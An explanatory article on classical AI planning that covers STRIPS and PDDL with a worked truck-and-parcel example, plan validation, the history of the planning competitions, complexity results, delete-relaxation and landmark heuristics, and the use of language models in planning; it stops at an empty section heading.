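# Classical planning languages (PDDL, HTN planning, SHOP2) and their combination with large language models

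## What is a classical planning problem, and how is one written down?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A person describes the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Researchers have applied the technique to robots, lifts, freight and factory lines. Most planning research aims to build domain-independent planners. Unlike a satnav, which can only find routes, these planners contain no knowledge of roads or lifts and take the whole description of the task as input, so the same planner can solve different kinds of problems.

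Classical planning is the simplest form of automated planning, and most of the field's benchmarks and competitions are built on it. Its standard notation since 1998 has been PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a second tradition, adds human-written recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Since about 2022, researchers have been combining both kinds of planning with large language models.

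### What classical planning assumes

A planning problem is "classical" if it meets a set of simplifying assumptions. The University of Edinburgh's *Automated Planning* lecture notes list eight, of which three matter most. First, the planner starts with complete information, so if a truck has to fetch a parcel, the planner knows where both are. Second, every action has exactly one outcome, so a truck that sets off for depot B always arrives there. Third, only the planner's own actions change anything, so nobody else moves the parcel while the truck is on the road.

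The other five assumptions are less obvious. The number of possible states is finite. The goal is a condition on the final state only, which rules out a request like "deliver the parcel without going through the city centre". The plan is a list of actions with no branches or loops, the actions take no time, and the world does not change while the planner runs. Nau (2025), in *Learning with Deterministic Models*, adds that there is only one actor and that no two actions overlap.

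Because every action in a classical planning problem has one predictable outcome, a planner with full knowledge of the first state can compute every later state. A fixed list of actions is therefore enough, and nobody has to observe the world while the plan is carried out. If actions can have several outcomes, the plan may need branches and loops, and whoever carries it out must observe which outcome occurred.

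Few real depots meet these conditions. Classical planning is still practical because richer models are much harder to build and reason with, and if the real world departs from the model only occasionally and without grave consequences, one can run the planner again from the current state.

### States, actions and plans

The model that classical planners share goes back to work on robots at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem-solving program of the same name and is mainly concerned with what is now called the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green expressed the results of actions as logical statements, so it also needed statements for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a box that stays in the corner when the robot drives from one place to another. After each move, the program might have to prove that the box was still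 there. STRIPS instead lists only what each action makes true (the add list) and what it makes false (the delete list), and everything else is assumed to stay the same.

Their original states were sets of formulas in first-order logic, and the program needed a theorem prover to decide whether an action was possible. The modern version is much plainer. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, a recent planning system, give the usual definitions. A state $s$ is a set of atoms, which are simple facts such as "truck 1 is at depot A". Atoms in the set are true and all others are false. An action $a$ has a cost and three sets of atoms: its preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, its add effects $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and its delete effects $\mathrm{del}(a)$. The action is applicable in $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, that is, if all its preconditions are true there. Applying it leads to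 the successor state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

The goal is also a set of atoms, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order, starting from the initial state, and that leads to a goal state. The cost of the plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

The order of operations in the formula matters, since deletes come before adds. If an atom appears in both sets, it ends up true.

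### A truck and a parcel in PDDL

In this example, a truck is at depot A and a parcel is at depot B. The goal is to have the parcel at A. The truck can drive between depots, load parcels and unload them.

PDDL splits this description into two parts, usually two files. The planning domain defines the reusable parts: the types of object, the kinds of fact that can be true of them (the predicates), and the actions. The planning problem gives the objects, initial state and goal of one particular task. Drew McDermott and colleagues designed the language for a planning competition, as their manual, *PDDL* (1998), explains, so that different planners could run on the same problems in the same notation. That contest became the International Planning Competition (IPC), which still supplies most of the field's benchmarks. Later versions of PDDL can express far more than the example needs.

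The domain looks like this:

```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck parcel place)
  (:predicates
    (truck-at ?t - truck ?x - place)
    (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?x - place)
    (in ?p - parcel ?t - truck))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (truck-at ?t ?from)
    :effect (and (truck-at ?t ?to)
                 (not (truck-at ?t ?from))))
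  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?x) (parcel-at ?p ?x))
    :effect (and (in ?p ?t)
                 (not (parcel-at ?p ?x))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?x) (in ?p ?t))
    :effect (and (parcel-at ?p ?x)
                 (not (in ?p ?t)))))
```

The first line names the domain. `:requirements` lists the parts of PDDL that the file uses, here the basic STRIPS model and types, because most planners support only some of the language. `:types` defines three kinds of object, and `:predicates` defines three kinds of fact: a truck is at a place, a parcel is at a place, and a parcel is in a truck. A name that begins with a question mark is a variable, and `?t - truck` means that `?t` can only stand for a truck.

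Each `:action` is a template with variables for its parameters. `drive` takes a truck, an origin and a destination. Its precondition is that the truck is at the origin, and its effect is that the truck is at the destination and no longer at the origin. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the effect marks a deleted fact with `not`. `load` requires the truck and parcel to be at the same place; afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer at that place. `unload` reverses this.

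The problem is shorter:

```
(define (problem fetch-parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects truck1 - truck parcel1 - parcel a b - place)
  (:init (truck-at truck1 a) (parcel-at parcel1 b))
  (:goal (parcel-at parcel1 a)))
```

The problem definition starts with its name, its domain, and the four objects with their types. `:init` describes the initial state. It lists only the atoms that are true, and any atom not listed is false, so it doesn't need to include the fact that the parcel is not yet in the truck. `:goal` is the condition to reach. It leaves out the truck, which may end up anywhere.

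Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates have no meaning of their own. `in` means "loaded on the truck" only because the `load` action adds it and the `unload` action requires and deletes it. Renaming `in` to `qz7` throughout the domain and problem files leaves a classical planner with exactly the same problem to solve.

Before searching, a planner typically grounds the description by replacing the variables with actual objects. Here that gives five atoms and eight actions, including two pointless drives, from A to A and from B to B. Each of these deletes and adds the same atom, and because the formula applies deletions first, the truck stays where it is. The truck can be in two places and the parcel in three, counting the truck itself, so at most six states are reachable from the initial state. With ten trucks, a hundred parcels and fifty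 places, the domain file stays the same and the problem file grows to a page or two, but the number of states exceeds $10^{194}$.

A four-step plan solves the small problem:

| Step | Action | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | | `truck-at truck1 a`, `parcel-at parcel1 b` |
| 1 | `drive truck1 a b` | `truck-at truck1 a` | `truck-at truck1 b` | `truck-at truck1 b`, `parcel-at parcel1 b` |
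| 2 | `load parcel1 truck1 b` | `parcel-at parcel1 b` | `in parcel1 truck1` | `truck-at truck1 b`, `in parcel1 truck1` |
| 3 | `drive truck1 b a` | `truck-at truck1 b` | `truck-at truck1 a` | `truck-at truck1 a`, `in parcel1 truck1` |
| 4 | `unload parcel1 truck1 a` | `in parcel1 truck1` | `parcel-at parcel1 a` | `truck-at truck1 a`, `parcel-at parcel1 a` |

Step 1 requires only that the truck is at A, which is true in the initial state. Step 2 requires the truck and the parcel to be at B, which is true after step 1. After step 2, the parcel is in the truck and no longer "at" any place. Step 3 therefore moves the parcel to A without changing any fact about it. `in parcel1 truck1` remains true because `drive` does not delete it, following the convention of Nilsson and Fikes. Step 4 requires the parcel to be in the truck and the truck to be at A. It makes the parcel "at" A, and the goal holds.

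### Checking a plan

A validator is a program that carries out the check we did by hand in that table. The best known is VAL. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace its origin to the 2002 competition, whose organisers first gave the competition language a precise semantics. This made it possible to program the test, because people now agreed on what a valid plan was.

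A validator takes the domain, the problem and a candidate plan and simulates the plan from the initial state. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system that uses a VAL-style validator for feedback, lists the checks. For every action, the objects must exist and have the right types, and all preconditions must be true in the current state. The goal must hold at the end. When a check fails, SCOPE extracts the number of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals from the validator's error trace.

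A plan for the truck can fail in two ways. If the plan is to drive to B, drive back and unload, the validator stops at step 3 because the parcel was never loaded, so the precondition `in parcel1 truck1` does not hold. If the plan is to drive to B, load and drive back, every action is applicable, but the plan fails because the final state lacks `parcel-at parcel1 a`. A human dispatcher who saw the truck in the yard might well call the parcel delivered, but the domain does not treat a parcel as being at A while it is still in the truck.

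Checking a plan takes little computation because it follows a single path, whereas a planner may have to explore an enormous number of them. A validator is also easier to trust because it can be a smaller and simpler program than a planner, and *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues that such programs are easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes. VAL is not quite that small or simple, however. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found cases in which VAL accepted incorrect plans and others in which it crashed on correct ones. They defined a valid plan in the language of a theorem prover, using 50 lines compared with 224 in VAL, and proved that their own checker, which ran about as fast as VAL, implements that definition. Experiments with language models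 still commonly use VAL to check plans, so its bugs leave some doubt about their results, though probably not much.

The larger limitation is that even a perfect validator checks a plan only against the description, and the description can be wrong. Pereira and colleagues found an example in the training problems of the 2023 competition. In one problem from Floortile, a domain in which robots move on a grid of tiles, the initial state listed one tile as both occupied by a robot and clear. A second robot could therefore move onto the occupied tile, and a validator would have accepted it. The organisers have since corrected the file.

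### What counts as solving a problem

The four-step plan is not the only valid one. The truck could also drive to B, load the parcel, unload it, load it again, drive back and unload it. In satisficing planning, any valid plan will do, while optimal planning requires a plan of least cost. If every action costs one, the least possible cost here is four, because the truck must drive to B, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. If only driving has a cost, the six-step plan is optimal too. A PDDL domain can define such costs, for instance by making the cost of a drive equal to the distance between its two ends.

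Optimal planning is much harder, because the planner must also prove that no better plan exists. In Blocksworld, the field's standard puzzle of stacking blocks on a table, one can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This is easy but often wastes moves. Finding the shortest plan requires working out which blocks can stay where they are and in what order to move the rest. Planners that guarantee optimality usually rely on a heuristic that estimates the remaining cost from a given state and never overestimates it.

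A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property is worth much alone. For example, a program that never returns a plan is sound. Adding a correct validator and discarding the plans that fail makes any source of candidate plans sound, however unreliable the source is. There is no comparable way to guarantee completeness, because a validator cannot supply a plan that the source never proposed.

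A complete planner is guaranteed to find a plan eventually if one exists, but it may run out of time or memory first. Researchers therefore compare planners by coverage, the number of test problems that a system solves within fixed limits. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave each classical planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Of the 360 problems, LAMA, a long-established satisficing planner, solved 204, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition, solved 234. Coverage figures mean little without knowing the problems and limits used, and changing the size of the problems can change the figures a great deal.

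### Where language models come in

A large language model is a program trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next token, a fragment of a word. By predicting repeatedly, it writes answers, essays or computer code. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long working before it answers. On some planning problems, Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used its entire allowance of 65,536 tokens on this working. A language model can take four roles in planning. First, it can write the plan itself, given the domain and the problem. This method is neither sound nor complete, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every answer with VAL and discarded the failures. Second, it can translate a request in ordinary language into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys about 80 papers on using language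 models to construct planning models in this way. Third, it can write planner code. In LeanPlan, a model writes a heuristic once for each domain, and the planner reuses it on new problems without calling the model again. Fourth, it can write the recipes for HTN planning, as *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) explores. Of the four uses, this is the one that has traditionally required people to write the most by hand.

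## How did PDDL develop, and what can it express?

The delivery domain, with its truck and parcel, uses only the basic STRIPS part of PDDL. The full language can also describe fuel, travel times and roads that the truck must avoid. Researchers added most of these features between 2002 and 2008, usually in one batch for each planning competition.

### From STRIPS to PDDL

In STRIPS, an action always has the same effects. This is awkward for a truck with several parcels, because which parcels move with the truck depends on which ones are on board. The delivery domain dodges the difficulty by treating a loaded parcel as being at no place at all until the truck unloads it. In the late 1980s Edwin Pednault proposed a richer notation, the Action Description Language (ADL), in which an effect can depend on the current state. ADL also has quantifiers ("every parcel", "some truck") and lets conditions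 contain "or" and "not". PDDL took over these features, so one could add the following to the effects of `drive`:

```
(forall (?p - parcel)
  (when (in ?p ?t) (and (parcel-at ?p ?to) (not (parcel-at ?p ?from)))))
```

Driving then changes the location of the truck and every parcel in it. If `load` also stopped deleting `parcel-at`, a loaded parcel would always be at the truck's location, so the plan of driving to B, loading and driving back would reach the goal without unloading.

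A program can translate ADL into plain STRIPS, but the result is sometimes much larger. The obvious translation replaces `drive` with one version for each possible load, so ten parcels make 1,024 versions of every drive. Other translations need fewer actions but make the plans longer. For the 2023 competition, the organisers modelled Rubik's Cube with many conditional effects that no translator could remove without greatly increasing the size of the problem. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that half of the 22 planners in the optimal track supported such effects poorly or not at all.

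The manual for the 1998 language, *PDDL*, says that McDermott's committee made it roughly as expressive as ADL for conditions and roughly as expressive as UMCP, an HTN planner, for actions. The committee meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain, which is what actions exist and what they do. McDermott later put the principle as "physics, not advice", meaning that a PDDL domain contains no hints about which action to try first.

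The 1998 version of PDDL had far more features than planners could handle. McDermott (2000) reports in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that all five entrants worked in the STRIPS framework with slight extensions, and that the attempt to include other forms of planning failed because of technical and organisational problems. Fahiem Bacchus cut the language down for the next competition. The features he dropped included numbers, axioms and hierarchical actions, according to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, which lists the documents that define each version. Numbers returned in 2002 and axioms in 2004. Hierarchical actions never returned to the competition's PDDL; the HTN tracks, which began in 2020, use a separate extension called HDDL.

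### What the later versions added

| Version | Competition | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL 1.2 | 1998 | STRIPS actions, types, ADL conditions and effects |
| PDDL 2.1 | 2002 | Numbers, actions with durations, a measure of plan quality |
| PDDL 2.2 | 2004 | Derived predicates, facts that change at set times |
| PDDL 3.0 | 2006 | Constraints on the whole course of a plan, preferences |
| PDDL 3.1 | 2008 | Functions whose values are objects |

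PDDL 2.1 was the largest step. Maria Fox and Derek Long designed it for the 2002 competition, which they also ran, because they wanted planners to deal with resources and time. With numbers, a truck can run out of fuel:

```
:precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?from) (>= (fuel ?t) (distance ?from ?to)))
:effect (and (truck-at ?t ?to) (not (truck-at ?t ?from)) (decrease (fuel ?t) (distance ?from ?to)))
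```

The problem file gives the starting values, for instance `(= (fuel truck1) 60)`. PDDL 2.1 also lets an action take time. Its conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout, and its effects can occur at the start or the end, so two trucks can be on the road at once. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) describes a contest that offered most domains in four variants: plain STRIPS, STRIPS with numbers, actions with simple durations, and actions whose duration depends on their parameters, as driving time depends on distance.

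For the 2004 version, Edelkamp and Hoffmann brought axioms back under the name of derived predicates. Actions cannot change a derived predicate directly; a rule determines its truth from other facts. A place is reachable, for example, if a road leads to it from another reachable place. This rule refers to itself, and ordinary first-order logic cannot express such recursion. At ICAPS 2026, the field's main conference, Claudia Grundke and Gabriele Röger reported that PDDL axioms are equivalent in power to least fixed point logic, which adds this kind of recursion to first-order logic. Edelkamp and Hoffmann also introduced timed initial literals, facts that become true or false at a set time regardless of the plan, such as depot B being closed from six.

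PDDL 3.0 lifted the rule that a goal concerns only the final state. The request to deliver the parcel without going through the city centre becomes one line in the problem file:

```
(:constraints (always (not (truck-at truck1 centre))))
```

A preference is a soft constraint, which a plan may violate, though the violation can count against the plan's quality. PDDL 3.1, the last official version, made a smaller but convenient change to the notation. A function can return a truck's single location, replacing separate atoms for each place the truck might be.

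Fox and Long also wrote PDDL+, an extension for worlds that keep changing on their own. For example, after an action opens a fuel valve, a process raises the fuel level continuously. If no action closes the valve in time, an overflow event occurs. The planner chooses the actions, while processes and events start whenever their conditions hold.

All these languages assume that each action has a predictable result. PPDDL, the language of the planning competition's first probabilistic track in 2004, attaches probabilities to effects, so that a truck might arrive nine times out of ten and break down otherwise. The planner then has to produce a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, instead of a fixed list of actions. Scott Sanner's RDDL replaced PPDDL in the competition in 2011. An RDDL file specifies how each variable's next value depends on the current state and the chosen actions,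 and it can also mark part of the state as hidden from the planner.

### Thirty planners, one set of files

The shared notation made planning competitions possible, and the first took place over four days at a conference in 1998. Its organisers tried to score each planner with a single number that combined speed, plan length and performance relative to the others. According to Long and Fox, this gave counter-intuitive results in certain cases, and the organisers reported length and time separately instead. Two years later there were 17 entrants, and Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, found them orders of magnitude faster than the 1998 planners.

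The classical part of the contest has had separate tracks for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004, and an agile track, which rewards only speed, since 2014. In 2023 each planner had 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per problem, or five minutes in the agile track. An optimal planner earned one point for each problem it solved. A satisficing planner earned $C^*/C$, where $C$ is the cost of its best plan and $C^*$ the cost of a reference plan, so a plan of cost 6 scored 0.67 if the reference cost 4. In the agile track, a planner that solved a problem within one second earned a full point, and one that took $T$ seconds earned

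$$1 - \frac{\log T}{\log 300}.$$

Solving a problem in 10 seconds scores 0.60, while solving it in 150 seconds scores 0.12. Taitler and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because problems get exponentially harder as they grow.

Competition entrants now submit their source code, and the organisers run it. Before 2008, entrants did not have to disclose their code. For *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues collected old planners and got them to run on modern computers. They left out the SGPlan family. When they inspected the code of its 2008 entry, they confirmed that it had competed unfairly by relying on knowledge of specific domains.

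The 2023 competition had five tracks, more than any before it. The classical track drew 65 entries, many of them variants of the same program, compared with 11 for HTN planning, six for numeric planning, six for planners that learn from example problems, and four for probabilistic planning. Ragnarok won the optimal track and DecStar won the agile one. Of the 65 classical entries, 25 described themselves as portfolios, which divide the time among several planning methods. Critics object that a portfolio can win mainly because of one component that somebody else wrote. The organisers admitted portfolios anyway, because entrants would have had an incentive to get around any definition of the term.

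LAMA, which the organisers ran only as a baseline, first appeared in 2008. No entrant in the agile track outscored it, and only three in the satisficing track did. This led Lequen and colleagues to ask whether the field had advanced at all. They ran 29 planners from ten competitions on 42 domains, with problems rescaled to challenge modern planners, and counted how many each solved in 30 minutes. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems, Fast Forward (2000) solved 537, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 644, and Levitron (2023) solved 953. Lequen and colleagues call the progress since 2008 steady, which is fair over the whole period, though the best planner from 2018 had already solved 926. Some old planners are still hard to beat on particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in a domain called Scanalyzer, where most of the 2023 planners solved no more than 20.

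### The 2026 competition

For its 2026 numeric tracks (optimal, satisficing and agile), the International Planning Competition kept the two fragments of PDDL 2.1 it used in 2023, neither of which includes durations. In simple numeric planning, an action can raise or lower a number only by a constant, and conditions compare linear expressions such as $x + 2y \geq 10$. The `drive` action with fuel fits this fragment, since the distance between two given depots never changes. Linear numeric planning also lets an action set a number directly or change it by a linear combination of other numbers. An action that fills the tank to capacity, whatever its current level, needs this larger fragment.

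The 2023 numeric track had left much room for improvement. All six entries came from two teams. One team's NLM planners won every subtrack, but in satisficing planning no entrant improved on the organisers' baseline, a standard search with published heuristics. The baseline's advantage came from the simple problems. It solved none of the problems in the linear version of a sailing domain, where one of the NLM planners solved problems up to the 14th of 20.

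In 2026 the competition's organisers evaluated the entrants on new benchmarks, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* (2026), and presented the results in Dublin on 1 July. Several entrants were built on Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, a planner that estimates remaining cost by solving simplified versions of a numeric problem.

The competition also announced its first track for epistemic planning, where goals and preconditions can refer to what someone knows. A goal might be that the dispatcher knows the parcel has arrived and the driver does not. PDDL has no notation for this, and researchers had been using incompatible languages. The organisers of the *International Epistemic Planning Competition* therefore wrote a new one, EPDDL. Besides the domain and problem, an EPDDL description has libraries of action types, such as public announcements and private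 observations, which specify who learns what when an action takes place.

### What expressiveness costs

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a grounded STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete questions are the hardest of these.

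Polynomial memory is enough because a program can check for a plan without ever storing it. The program guesses one action at a time and remembers only the current state and the number of steps so far. With $n$ atoms there are at most $2^n$ states, so if the program has taken more than $2^n$ steps it has repeated a state and can give up, and a counter of that size needs only about $n$ bits. (A known theorem turns the guessing into a systematic search that still uses polynomial memory.)

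The difficulty is time, because even the shortest plan can be very long. Suppose a row of $n$ switches is all off and the goal is to turn them all on. An action can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and it then turns those switches off. Only one action is possible at each step, and the row counts up in binary, so the only plan has $2^n - 1$ steps. With 30 switches, the problem description fits on a few pages, but the plan has 1,073,741,823 steps.

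Given Bylander's result, most computer scientists believe that no planner can be fast on every problem, and no known algorithm comes close. The result concerns the worst case, however, and particular domains can be much easier. Blocksworld problems, for example, are easy to solve if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest possible.

With numeric variables, the question of whether a plan exists becomes undecidable in general, as Malte Helmert proved in 2002 and *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* notes. No program can answer it correctly for every numeric planning problem. This is because a number without an upper limit allows infinitely many states. A machine with just two unlimited counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero, can carry out any computation. A numeric planning problem can imitate such a machine, with two numbers as the counters, one action for each instruction,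 and the goal that the machine stops. A program that could always tell whether a plan exists could therefore also tell whether any computation stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Simple numeric planning is enough for this construction.

Undecidability is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. A planner can try all plans of one step, then two steps, and so on, and it will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever. Taitler and colleagues note that the question becomes decidable again if the numbers have suitable bounds, as the fuel in a real tank does. A 30-minute limit also makes the difference between planning with and without numbers smaller than the theory suggests, because in either case a planner that runs out of time has not shown that the problem is unsolvable. Proving that no plan exists is a separate task, and ICAPS lists a 2016 competition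 devoted to it.

### What PDDL leaves out

The main versions of PDDL have no notation for uncertain outcomes or for other agents with their own goals. Extensions cover both, but each needs its own planners, and researchers have put much more work into classical planners. The main versions also leave out advice to the planner on how to search. In the 2000 competition, a few teams wrote such advice by hand as control rules for each domain, which gave their planners a clear advantage in most domains. In 2002, Long and Fox tried to measure how much effort these rules take but found no useful way to do it. Because PDDL leaves this advice out, people can write a domain without knowing how the planner works, and planners written years later can read the same file. The Planner Museum could run old domains on new planners, and new domains on old planners, only because of this, though it had to translate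 some newer constructs for the older planners.

PDDL also has no built-in common sense. The delivery domain doesn't limit how much a truck can hold, so a plan that puts a hundred parcels into one truck is valid unless the domain's author thinks to add a limit.

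## How do classical planners find plans?

A PDDL file contains no guidance on how to search, so a planner has to derive its own from the actions' preconditions and effects. Most strong planners do this by working out how hard a simplified version of the problem would be to solve.

### Why blind search fails

The most obvious method is breadth-first search. The program tries every action applicable in the initial state, then every action applicable in each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. The truck-and-parcel problem has at most six reachable states, so the search finishes immediately.

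Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, uses a slightly larger delivery problem. Two cities have seven locations between them, three cars stay within their own cities, one truck drives between the cities, and there are two parcels. Each parcel can be at one of seven locations or in one of four vehicles, which makes 11 possibilities. Two of the cars can each be in four places, the third car in three and the truck in two, so there are

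$$11 \times 11 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 11{,}616$$

states. A computer can go through these in a fraction of a second, but every further parcel multiplies the number by 11. With ten parcels there are about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ states, and a planner that examined a million per second would need 29 days to see them all. With 12 parcels it would need more than nine years. Breadth-first search can stop when it reaches the goal, but first it has to go through every state that is closer to the start. It treats a state in which nine of ten parcels have arrived no differently from one in which the truck has been driving in circles.

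*SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) tested blind search on models of business software, in which a planner has to bring a business object to a required status, such as "released". It found blind search "quite hopeless", except on objects with few status variables and on goals with only one or two conditions. Blind search was worse even at showing that a goal is impossible, which it did in 1.60% of cases, compared with 5.99% for a search with a heuristic.

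### Graphplan and planning as satisfiability

Two methods from the 1990s brought the first large gains in speed. Graphplan, by Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst, builds a graph in layers: the facts true at the start, the actions possible then, the facts that could be true one step later, and so on. It also marks pairs that cannot occur together, such as the truck being at A and at B. Once a layer contains all the goals without a conflict between them, Graphplan works backwards to look for a plan, and adds another layer if it finds none. Planning as satisfiability, by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, turns the question of whether a plan with $k$ steps exists into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a general program that looks for a way to make a formula true. If the formula cannot be made true, the planner tries $k+1$. According to *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011),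 Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that SAT solvers would improve so fast that research on planning methods would become superfluous. So far they have been wrong. In the Planner Museum tests by Lequen and colleagues, Madagascar, a SAT-based planner from 2014, solved 380 problems, while Mercury, a heuristic search planner from the same year, solved 819.

Few planners used heuristic search at first. In the main track of the 1998 competition, three of the four planners used Graphplan or SAT ideas. The fourth was HSP, a heuristic search planner by Bonet and Geffner (*Planning as heuristic search*, 2001). In the first round, HSP solved 82 of 140 problems and the others solved 63 or 64 each, but HSP was often slower and its plans were often longer.

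### Ignoring what actions delete

A heuristic $h$ gives each state $s$ an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from there. Let $h^*(s)$ be the true cost of the cheapest plan from $s$. HSP's estimates come from the delete relaxation, a version of the problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. Applying an action then simply gives

$$s' = s \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

In the relaxed version of the parcel problem, driving the truck from A to B puts it at B but doesn't remove the fact that it is at A. After the truck loads the parcel at B, it can immediately unload it at A, because the preconditions that the parcel is in the truck and the truck is at A both hold. The relaxed plan has three actions, whereas the real plan needs four because the truck has to drive back.

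The cost of an optimal relaxed plan from state $s$, written $h^+(s)$, is a lower bound on $h^*(s)$, the cost of an optimal real plan. Any real plan also works in the relaxed problem, because each state along the way contains at least the facts it would contain in the real problem, so all preconditions hold and the plan reaches the goal.

Finding some relaxed plan is easy because facts only accumulate, so no action can block a later one and no action is needed twice. Finding an optimal relaxed plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A planner needs an estimate for each of perhaps millions of states, so it uses an approximation.

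### Two estimates: $h_{\text{add}}$ and FF

Bonet and Geffner's additive heuristic, $h_{\text{add}}$, first estimates the cost of each atom separately. If every action costs one, the cost of an atom $p$ from state $s$ is

$$g_s(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \in s \\ \min\limits_{a:\, p \in \mathrm{add}(a)} \Big(1 + \sum\limits_{q \in \mathrm{pre}(a)} g_s(q)\Big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

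and the estimate for the state is the sum over the atoms in the goal $G$:

$$h_{\text{add}}(s) = \sum_{p \in G} g_s(p).$$

For the initial state of the parcel problem, the calculation runs as follows.

| Atom | Cheapest way to get it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| `truck-at truck1 a` | already true | 0 |
| `parcel-at parcel1 b` | already true | 0 |
| `truck-at truck1 b` | `drive truck1 a b` | 1 + 0 = 1 |
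| `in parcel1 truck1` | `load parcel1 truck1 b` | 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 |
| `parcel-at parcel1 a` | `unload parcel1 truck1 a` | 1 + (0 + 2) = 3 |

The goal is the last atom, so $h_{\text{add}} = 3$.

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, Fast Forward (FF), builds an actual relaxed plan and counts its actions. It runs Graphplan on the relaxed problem, where there are no conflicts and the backward pass never has to undo a choice. If $O_i$ is the set of actions chosen in layer $i$, and the goals first appear together in layer $m$, then

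$$h_{\text{FF}}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} |O_i|.$$

In the example, the parcel is first at A in layer 3. Working backwards, FF picks the unloading at A, then the loading at B that makes it possible, then the drive to B. It picks one action per layer, so $h_{\text{FF}} = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ as well.

The two estimates differ when goals share actions. Suppose several parcels are at B and all have to go to A. One trip is enough, but $h_{\text{add}}$ counts the drive to B once per parcel. A third heuristic, $h_{\max}$, takes the maximum wherever $h_{\text{add}}$ takes a sum, so it reflects only the goal with the highest estimate.

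| Parcels at B | Cheapest real plan | $h_{\text{FF}}$ | $h_{\text{add}}$ | $h_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 21 | 30 | 3 |

$h_{\max}$ never overestimates, but it is almost useless here. $h_{\text{FF}}$ doesn't overestimate in this example, but it can on other problems, because it uses the length of the relaxed plan that FF finds, which isn't always the shortest one.

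In addition to using the relaxed plan's length, a planner can use the plan to narrow its choice of actions. A truck may be able to drive to fifty places, but only a few of those drives achieve something that the relaxed plan needs next. FF tries these "helpful actions" first.

The example also shows the relaxation's main weakness. After the truck has driven to B, the relaxed plan is to load, drive to A and unload, which is again three actions. The estimates along the real plan are 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the first drive is necessary but doesn't lower the estimate. On larger problems, a search can spend a long time exploring many states with the same estimate. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) proves that if a planner could compute $h^+$ exactly, the number of steps needed to escape from such a region would have a fixed limit in 12 of 17 benchmark domains, however large the problem. This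 helps explain why such a crude simplification works so well, but it also means that the success depends on the domain and isn't guaranteed for a new one.

### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the parcel problem, `truck-at truck1 b` and `in parcel1 truck1` are landmarks, and the facts of the initial state and the goal are trivially landmarks. A planner can find many landmarks by working backwards from the goal. The parcel can only get to A by being unloaded there, and it must be in the truck to be unloaded, so being in the truck is a landmark. With two trucks, "in truck 1 or truck 2" is a landmark, but neither fact is a landmark by itself. Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, according to *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011), and so as hard in general as planning itself. Planners therefore use only the landmarks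 they can find quickly.

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks that a plan still has to achieve. The planner also uses the order in which landmarks must occur. For example, the truck has to be at A immediately before the parcel first arrives there. If the truck is now at B, it has to return to A, so the planner counts that landmark again. The count then includes the drive back, which the delete relaxation misses at the start. The count can be too high, because one action may achieve several landmarks at once.

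### Greedy search and A*

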